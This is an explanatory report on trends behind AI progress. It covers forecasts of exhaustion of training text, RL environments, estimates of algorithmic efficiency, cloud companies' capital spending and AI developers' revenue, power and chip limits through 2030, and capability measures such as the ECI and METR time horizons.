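To estimate how much text is available, Villalobos and colleagues started with the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes. These figures give a total of roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, has a median of 510 trillion and a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

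Developers would not want to use all of it. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could filter deduplicated web text down to 10% to 40% of its size without much loss of performance. They also allowed for training on the same text more than once, which could increase the effective stock up to fivefold. These adjustments give an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, enough for a compute-optimal run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They expected developers to reach that point between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or about a year earlier if developers trained on well over 20 tokens per parameter.

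Adding text from private messages and closed social media platforms could raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this would delay running out of data by only about a year and a half, even ignoring the privacy and legal problems.

### The forecast in late 2026

Grok 4's training run, the largest with a public estimate, used about a hundredth of the compute at which, according to the forecast, text will run out. If compute grows fivefold a year, it will reach that level in just under three years, which again points to 2028.

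The amount of text developers already use is harder to estimate. A compute-optimal run of Grok 4's size would need about 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the effective stock. But *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) says that frontier models may have up to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. At that ratio, a run with the same compute would use ten times as many tokens, or roughly the whole effective stock. This is an extreme case, since developers usually reserve the highest ratios for small models, and part of Grok 4's compute went to RL. Still, the shortage could arrive well before training runs reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

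The data shortage may already have started. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of high-quality internet text held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. This is a judgment about what would have happened with more text, not a measurement, but it fits with the weak returns from the largest pretraining runs.

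Repeating data during training helps, within limits. Villalobos and colleagues cite research which found that repetition could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. But Patel and Han note that filtering a dataset heavily and then training on what is left dozens of times works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality.

Synthetic data, which AI models generate, had a mixed record when Villalobos and colleagues revised their paper. Models trained repeatedly on model output could produce repetitive and unrealistic output, but synthetic data worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answer. By 2026, AI companies were using it widely. Forethought reports that purely synthetic data still often does worse than a mixture that includes some human text. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can extend a training set without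 hurting performance, which they call a crucial question.

### Whether RL replaces text

The biggest change since the forecast is in RL. An RL environment gives a model a task, a setting to work in (such as a software project) and a way to score the result. The model generates its own attempts, so one task can produce a lot of training material. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, which produces 32 million tokens from one task and costs $480. Using the task five times brings the compute cost to $2,400. Mechanize builds such tasks, so it has an interest in persuading developers to spend more on them, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

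Someone typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than three and a half years to write 32 million tokens. This comparison overstates the value of RL data, because many attempts are near-repeats and the model may learn little from each beyond whether it succeeded. But it shows why developers can buy useful quantities of RL tasks and could never buy enough ordinary text. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing full-time would add 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

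RL still depends on text, though. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that RL started working partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed at some tasks by chance. A model that never succeeds gets no signal about which behavior to reinforce.

Training data also depends on people. Forethought describes developers and their suppliers moving from crowdsourced workers to specialists, including former investment bankers whom OpenAI reportedly paid to build financial models as demonstrations. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Because skills learned through RL still seem to transfer poorly to other kinds of work, developers may need new environments for each kind.

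RL therefore mostly moves the shortage from text to tasks that someone can score reliably. The new shortage is less rigid because a company can pay for more tasks but can't enlarge the old web. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is also often easier than solving it, which makes tasks easier to supply and means RL can teach a model to outperform the people who built them. The shortage of tasks will probably limit progress first in work where good results are slow or difficult to judge. A shortage of text could end growth that depends on collecting more web pages without ending the growth of training as a whole.

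### How to measure better methods

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much training compute is needed to reach it each year. If the compute needed falls from 9 units to 3, efficiency has tripled. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early study of image recognition in which Hernandez and Brown reimplemented 15 models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

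The result depends on the chosen performance level. If the level is low, an old method can reach it with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to save little. If it is high, the old method might need an enormous amount, and nearly all the progress seems to come from better methods.

Three estimates of algorithmic progress in language models differ widely. They come from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025).

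| Estimate | Measure of performance | Models compared | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss in predicting text | 2012 to 2023, pretraining only | 3× (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Index built from 38 benchmarks | Record-setting models, without distilled ones | 6× (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Average of ten benchmarks | Lowest-compute models at each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted mean) |

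Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a formula for loss, similar to Hoffmann's, in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year. They assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could substantially bias their estimate of algorithmic progress in either direction.

Ho, Denain and colleagues used a capability index, an earlier scaling of the ECI, and assumed that

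capability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here *k* is the return to compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k*, an average of 0.168, comes from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Among record-setting models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would have required e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute each year. But only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. Using Llama 2 alone gives fourfold progress a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold.

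Scher took a more direct approach. For each of several benchmark scores, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell by between about twofold and 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. The highest rate came from a series that starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with an estimated one-tenth, roughly, of the compute. As Scher acknowledges, methods did not improve that much in a week. When he removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, the weighted mean rate fell to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold.

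Scher's rates are higher mainly because he measures catch-up progress, or how quickly others can match a result with less compute once somebody has achieved it. The follower can train on the leader's output, which is called distillation, and the follower's total excludes the leader's compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Scher also used each reasoning model's score at its highest effort, so some of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from using more inference compute. Newer models may also be better prepared for the particular benchmarks.

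The rise from 3× to 6× to 16× therefore partly reflects differences in what each method counts, and does not by itself show that progress sped up. Anson Ho, who led the first two papers, now guesses that the rate is about 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He thinks progress may have sped up recently but isn't sure. Testing this would require applying one method to the years before and after reasoning models appeared, which none of the three headline estimates does. The 2024 paper looked for an earlier change and found no clear fall in the rate after the transformer, the design behind most language models, was introduced in 2017.

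### Better methods that need more compute

The first two estimates also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began by changing one component at a time in small transformers. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two, and together they cut it by less than a factor of ten, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

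They then trained transformers and LSTMs (the kind of network that transformers replaced) at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. But transformers with and without the improvements made after 2017 differed by about the same factor at every size.

Scaling laws explain how a saving can grow. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls as aC^(−p) with the old method and as bC^(−q) with the new one. To match the old method at compute *C*, the new one needs only C/f, where

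f = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q).

The saving *f* is the same at every scale if *p* and *q* are equal, but it grows with compute if *q* is larger, even without further inventions.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated efficiency gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. Switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla split between model size and data gave 3.7-fold, and everything else gave 2.6-fold, for a combined gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the combined gain, and both depend on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of research might have given only about a 20-fold gain.

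Most of the gain between 2012 and 2023 required both the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the growth in compute, so progress cannot be divided cleanly between better ideas and more compute. The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which model is the baseline. If developers train the same kind of modern transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year, while its advantage over a simpler transformer stays at about twofold. A steady efficiency trend may therefore partly be compute growth counted twice, and measured efficiency gains could slow if compute growth slowed.

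The exact numbers are not very reliable. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents can change the result greatly. An earlier version of the paper implied a gain of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP, and the higher compute explains only part of the difference between the two versions' estimates. The general point is more reliable because it requires only that the transformer's line be steeper than the LSTM's. But it doesn't explain why models kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is a more likely reason.

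Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of better data and better training recipes from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of seven public recipes and seven public text collections, roughly one of each per year, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data alone reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes alone reduced it 3.7-fold. Using the newest of both reduced it about 15-fold, well short of the 44-fold reduction expected if the two gains multiplied.

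Patel and Han point out that large models may benefit less from careful filtering. Many improvements to models also matter because they make very large runs possible. But if much "algorithmic" progress comes from better selection from the same web pages, it relies on the same limited stock of text as the growth in dataset size.

Neither data nor algorithmic efficiency shows a clear change in its rate of growth. Datasets have grown about as fast as the growth in compute would predict, and the efficiency estimates are too uncertain to rule out a rise from threefold to ninefold progress a year. There is better evidence that the sources of progress have changed. Before the first reasoning models, developers improved their data mostly by collecting and filtering existing text. They now also pay for tasks on which models can practise. But too little about post-training is public to say how much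 of the recent progress came from this change.

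## Investment, revenue and the limits on further growth

Spending on larger training runs, and on the chips that then run the models for customers, is now large enough to follow in company accounts. The usual measure is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Unlike a change in the trend of a capability index, a change in the spending trend can't result from the choice of scale, but it can still result from higher prices or optimism.

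### What the cloud companies spend

Analysts usually add up the capital spending of four US companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, a rise of 77%, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the companies' own guidance for 2026, which totaled at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft made the only cut in October, of $5 billion, and blamed suppliers for delivering capacity late.

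Fitzgerald also puts third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. That is also 84% of what the four companies spent in all of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion. Spending therefore grew by roughly 64% in 2025 and will grow by 76–80% in 2026 if the companies keep to their plans. Two annual growth rates, taken from different counts, are too few to establish a trend break.

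The total also leaves out other large builders. SpaceX, which is expanding the Colossus data centres, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

The source of the money has clearly changed. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' capex rose 93% to $496.7 billion, while their operating cash flow rose only 24% to $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish market report. A year earlier, operating cash flow exceeded capex by $144 billion. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in. Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta $95 billion. Investors reacted badly, and the four companies lost about $900 billion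 in market value after publishing their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

### Why spending can mark a phase

AlphaGo Zero cost DeepMind an estimated $35 million in 2017, which a large company can write off if the research fails. Spending of $725 billion a year is too large to write off, and it makes AI an industrial investment, with lenders, shareholders and contracts that outlast any one model. Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases by November 2026, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with some payments running to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). This is good evidence that companies are preparing for a change in use by building capacity for production, although demand may not fill it.

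Capex is weak evidence of technical progress because it reflects what executives expect to sell in a few years' time, and they can all be wrong together, as railway and telecom investors sometimes were. Suppliers also fund some of the demand, which makes their order books less independent evidence of it. When Anthropic went public, seven companies agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares privately, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). They include Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron, all of which sell things that Anthropic or its data centres need.

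### What the AI companies earn

Revenue is better evidence, because much of it comes from customers outside the industry. Until October 2026, most figures for the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were "annualised revenue", which is recent sales scaled up to a year. (OpenAI's version combines active subscriptions with a projection of recent usage.) Anthropic then published its share-offering documents, which contain actual revenue for past periods. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026) gives the annual figures, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the later quarters.

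OpenAI remains private, and its annualized revenue figure for 2025 comes from its finance chief, as Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The latest figures come from unnamed sources in two stories: Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), carried by The Straits Times, and The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), carried by Hindustan Times.

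| Company | Period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | $41 million | Company filing |
| Anthropic | 2024 | $386 million | Company filing |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.6 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic | July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company filing |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6 billion, annualised | Company statement |
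| OpenAI | 2025 | over $20 billion, annualised | Company statement |
| OpenAI | July–September 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | $50 billion, annualised | Unnamed sources |

Revenue figures from unnamed sources deserve caution. In August 2026 Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. The filing later supported this, since $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year. In late September Axios put OpenAI's annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion. That is hard to reconcile with its revenue of $10 billion for the whole quarter, or with a later report that its annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September and unchanged two months later.

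### One fast grower can bend the total

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. His revenue total for the frontier companies excludes Google's Gemini, whose sales are hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in early 2026. The growth rate therefore rose over the period, although the line looks nearly straight on a logarithmic chart.

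Todd's explanation is that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the growth rate of total revenue moved towards Anthropic's as its share increased.

| Year | Firm A (3× a year) | Firm B (10× a year) | Total | Growth of total | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 270 | 100 | 370 | 3.7× | 27% |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 4.9× | 55% |
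| 3 | 2,430 | 10,000 | 12,430 | 6.9× | 80% |

If *s* is B's share at the start of a year, the total grows by a factor of 3(1 − *s*) + 10*s*. The total's growth factor nearly doubles in two years, even though neither firm speeds up. The bend is real in the sense that the industry as a whole is growing faster. But it lasts only while B keeps up its pace, and B can no longer grow by taking A's customers once it has most of them. If B slowed to threefold growth in year 4, the total's growth would immediately fall from 6.9-fold to threefold.

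Todd therefore suggested watching whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold once it had most of the revenue, or slow to OpenAI's rate. Early evidence came in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic earned about 63% of the two companies' combined revenue and its quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, close to OpenAI's rate of nearly 50%. Their combined revenue grew at a pace of about 4.7-fold a year, the same as Todd's figure for 2025. OpenAI's growth then stalled in October and November, which people familiar with its finances attributed largely to a weak reception for its GPT-6.2 model.

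This looks more like a burst of growth at one company than a lasting change in the growth rate, though the evidence is thin. The two companies have counted revenue differently, so their combined total is only approximate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and noted claims that use of AI dips in the third quarter. Revenue also understates growth in use because prices have fallen. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%.

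Annualising also makes a burst of growth look more dramatic, because raising one quarter's growth to the fourth power magnifies whatever was unusual about it. Todd gives Anthropic's growth in the first quarter of 2026 as an annualised 81-fold. The filing implies revenue of about $4.7 billion for that quarter, some 2.3 times the quarter before, which annualises to about 30-fold. However, a quarter's revenue averages over three months and so lags behind the latest pace of sales.

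### What revenue has to cover

If what the four cloud companies buy in 2026 lasts five years on average, customers would have to pay $145 billion a year to cover the purchase price, before electricity, staff or interest. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $108 billion a year in the third quarter, and they pay only part of that to cloud companies. The cloud companies also have many other customers. Google Cloud's quarterly sales doubled over the year to $30.7 billion, according to Business Standard, although some of that is AI companies' spending counted a second time.

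Anthropic could meet its spending commitments for several years with ordinary growth, while OpenAI needs something like the growth of 2025 to resume. Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments, $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027. After that first year, the payments due by the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year, less than twice Anthropic's current revenue. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, or almost $190 billion a year if spread evenly over four years. That is nearly four times its annualised revenue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports, based on a single source, that OpenAI also had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter.

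### If spending kept growing at 77%

Starting from $725 billion in 2026, four more years of 77% growth give

725 × 1.77⁴ ≈ 7,100,

or about $7.1 trillion in 2030. US output was a little over $30 trillion in 2025. If it grows by 4.5% a year before inflation is taken out, it will be about $38 trillion in 2030, and four companies' capex would equal nearly a fifth of it. All private investment in the country, houses and factories included, is usually a little under a fifth. Some of the spending would be abroad, but this is still not a believable path.

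Capex growth will most likely slow. If capex grew by 24% a year, as the companies' operating cash did over the past year, it would reach about $1.7 trillion in 2030, or 4.5% of output. Faster growth would require either much more revenue from AI or outside money, year after year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America estimates capex of up to $1,163 billion in 2027, with spending exceeding the companies' cash by about $163 billion. That is about 60% growth on $725 billion. The estimate may cover more than four companies, in which case the slowdown it implies is larger.

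Slower growth in spending would slow the growth of compute. Epoch AI has assumed that a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years, or 1.41 times as much each year. At that rate, if spending grows 77% a year, the compute that companies buy grows 2.5-fold a year, which happens to match the current growth in AI chip sales. If spending grows 24% a year, the compute they buy grows only about 1.75-fold.

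### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Further growth also depends on whether there is enough supply of what the money is meant to buy. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be technically feasible by the end of the decade, assuming the trend of fourfold growth a year. Its estimate was about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which exceeds GPT-4's training compute by roughly the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch calculated a separate limit for each constraint.

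| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest feasible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The latency limit exists because each training step can start only after the previous one finishes. Processing more data per step helps only up to a point. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips.

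This was a forecast of what would be possible, and Epoch left open whether anyone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for it. That doubt has mostly gone, since Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026. Training compute is roughly on the forecast path. Epoch started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourfold growth a year from there gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ in July 2025 and 6.4 × 10²⁶ in July 2026. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, was well ahead of the path when xAI released it in 2025. A year later it was slightly behind the path but still the largest training run with a public estimate. Growing from that level in mid-2026 to 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take about a 3.8-fold increase each year.

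### Power and the grid

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100 chips. Each needs about 1,700 watts at peak once cooling and supporting equipment are included, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts (MW). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and training runs to last three times as long, spreading the work over more days. The power needed is then

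5,000 × 27 MW ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5,600 MW,

or about 6 gigawatts (GW). The United States generated 477 GW on average in 2023, so the country has enough electricity. Getting several gigawatts to one place is harder, because even aluminium smelters rarely use much more than one.

Later estimates are similar or higher. *Scaling Intelligence*, by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4–16 GW. If the trend in AI supercomputers continues, the leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 GW, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

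Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had a capacity of about 946 MW. The industry has thus nearly reached the bottom of Epoch's range for a single campus four years early. Capacity would have to grow by just over 50% a year to reach 6 GW by the end of 2030, and by over 80% a year to reach 9 GW by June 2030.

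The main obstacle to powering more chips is time rather than cost. Epoch calculated that paying for new gas plants to run all their chips would raise developers' hardware costs by only about 20%, or perhaps 40% by 2030. A gas or solar plant can be built in under two years, but a new US power plant recently waited about five years for permission to connect to the grid, a transmission line takes about ten years, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic reached a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators in September 2026, though Reuters could not verify the report.

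### Chips and memory

The steps that most limit AI chip production are making high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, and packaging the two together. Making the processor itself is less of a constraint. Epoch estimated that 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of the yearly capacity of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. In 2024 TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and one analyst firm expected memory volume to grow by 45% a year. Epoch estimated that AI chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year.

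Epoch estimates that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million. If the leading supercomputer's performance keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 20 million around mid-2029. But at Colossus 2's power use per unit of compute, such a machine would draw nearly 13 GW, more than Epoch thought a single site could get. This supports Epoch's view that power will run short before chips do, unless chips become much more efficient.

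Either limit can constrain growth without stopping it. Todd reports that the price of renting compute, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months in early 2026. Anthropic attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to compute under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. Demand was evidently outrunning supply for part of the year, though it isn't clear from these prices whether chips, memory or power was scarce. The supply is also fragile because most advanced chips are made in Taiwan. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic warned investors about this risk.

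Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, describes how growth could slow without hitting any of these ceilings. Companies prefer to scale up in steps of perhaps tenfold and check the results before committing to the next step. A step was quick when it meant renting a few more chips, but it can now mean building a data centre and may later mean building a chip factory. If a tenfold step takes one year, compute grows tenfold a year. The rate falls to about 3.2-fold if each step takes two years and 2.2-fold if it takes three, even if investors are still willing to pay for every step.

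## Tests of what AI models can do

Using more chips, text and money could in principle improve AI models very little, so claims that AI itself is progressing faster need evidence from tests of the models. A single benchmark tracks progress poorly because it is usually too hard for any model at first, and within a year or two the best models get nearly everything right, so it can't measure further gains. Most published estimates of changes in the speed of progress therefore use two longer series, the ECI and METR's time horizon, which avoid this problem in different ways.

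### One scale for many benchmarks

The ECI is based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who sat different exams. In its simplest form, a person's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on their ability minus the question's difficulty. An examiner can then compare someone who sat a hard exam with someone who sat an easy one, as long as enough other people sat both.

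The same method works for AI models. Suppose two benchmarks separate strong and weak models equally sharply, so that the index's formula reduces to σ(capability − difficulty), where σ is an S-shaped function. Model B takes both benchmarks. It scores 50% on the easier one, which means its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, and 12% on the harder one, which means that benchmark is 2 units above it. Model A takes only the easier benchmark and scores 27%, which puts it 1 unit below Model B. Model C takes only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark and 3 units above Model B. Model C is therefore 4 units more capable than Model A, although they never took the same test.

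Ho and colleagues, whose paper sets out the method behind the index, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three or fewer scores. They started every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty at zero, and a program adjusted these values until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The program does not use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

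Unlike true item response theory, the method uses a model's average score on each benchmark, because many benchmarks don't publish results for single questions. This makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary, since a benchmark split into two similar halves would count double. A single number per model also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The predictions were still fairly good, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks that had more than 40 scores.

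The most recent scores in the series are the least certain. Few models do well on a new benchmark at first, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard such benchmarks are. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 but 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. A break in the trend in 2026 would therefore be harder to detect than one in 2024.

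### Measuring tasks in hours

METR's series has a unit that people can picture. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve,

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where *t* is the human's time, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the number METR is looking for. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

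A hypothetical model with *h* = 4 hours and β = 0.7 would complete about 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. It would be too unreliable for four-hour tasks, and its time horizon at an 80% success rate would be only about one hour. The hours measure how demanding a task is for a person, not how long the model takes.

By this measure, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a different doubling time for each starting date.

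| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

These periods overlap, so the slope since 2019 includes the fast recent stretch, and the contrast with the years before 2024 is larger than the table suggests. But the shortest period also has the fewest models. Two later estimates show slower growth. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says "roughly every four months". A doubling time of 4.2 months means about sevenfold growth a year, which is about twice the long-run factor but far below seventeenfold.

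METR corrected its method in March 2026, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the 89-day pace, so the correction could lengthen that doubling time by days but not bring it close to 196 days.

The bigger problem is that the tasks have become too easy for the models. METR says that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. METR needs tasks that a model often fails in order to estimate where it succeeds half the time. If the hardest available tasks took people about 12 hours and a model completed nine out of ten of them, the curve would put its horizon at 106 hours, with β still at 0.7. If the model completed eight, its horizon would be 47 hours. Any doubt about β adds to the uncertainty.

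METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview an estimate of "at least 16 hours" and said its June 2026 estimates were not robust. METR's series is good evidence about what happened in 2024, but it can't show whether progress changed speed again in 2026.

### The bend in 2024

Several analyses have looked for a break in these series. The last two columns of this table give the rate of progress before and after the break.

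| Analysis | Measure | Break | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | ECI, earlier scale | April 2024 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | ECI | April 2024 | about 8 points a year | about 15 points a year |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | METR time horizon | October 2024 | – | 40% faster |
| Epoch AI, data to September 2026 | ECI, split by type of model | September 2024 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |

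Ho and colleagues used a program to fit a line with one bend and estimate the date of the bend. They counted a bend as an acceleration only if the slope at least doubled. In the real data, the slope increased by a factor of 1.95, just below that threshold.

Ho and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data. When the pace doubled and the noise was moderate, the method detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of the artificial series that had none, and in as many as 54% under the worst conditions. At the average false positive rate, a detection can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which would raise even odds to a probability of at most 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to flag possible accelerations for further checking.

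Further checking has mostly supported them. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, which gives the estimates of 8 and 15 points, used a version of the index that goes back to December 2021. Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Its interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122. The later analysis avoids those scores by starting from GPT-4 and still gives a ratio of about 2.2, so the speed-up doesn't depend on the oldest models. However, all three ECI estimates draw on much the same benchmark results, so they provide little independent support for one another.

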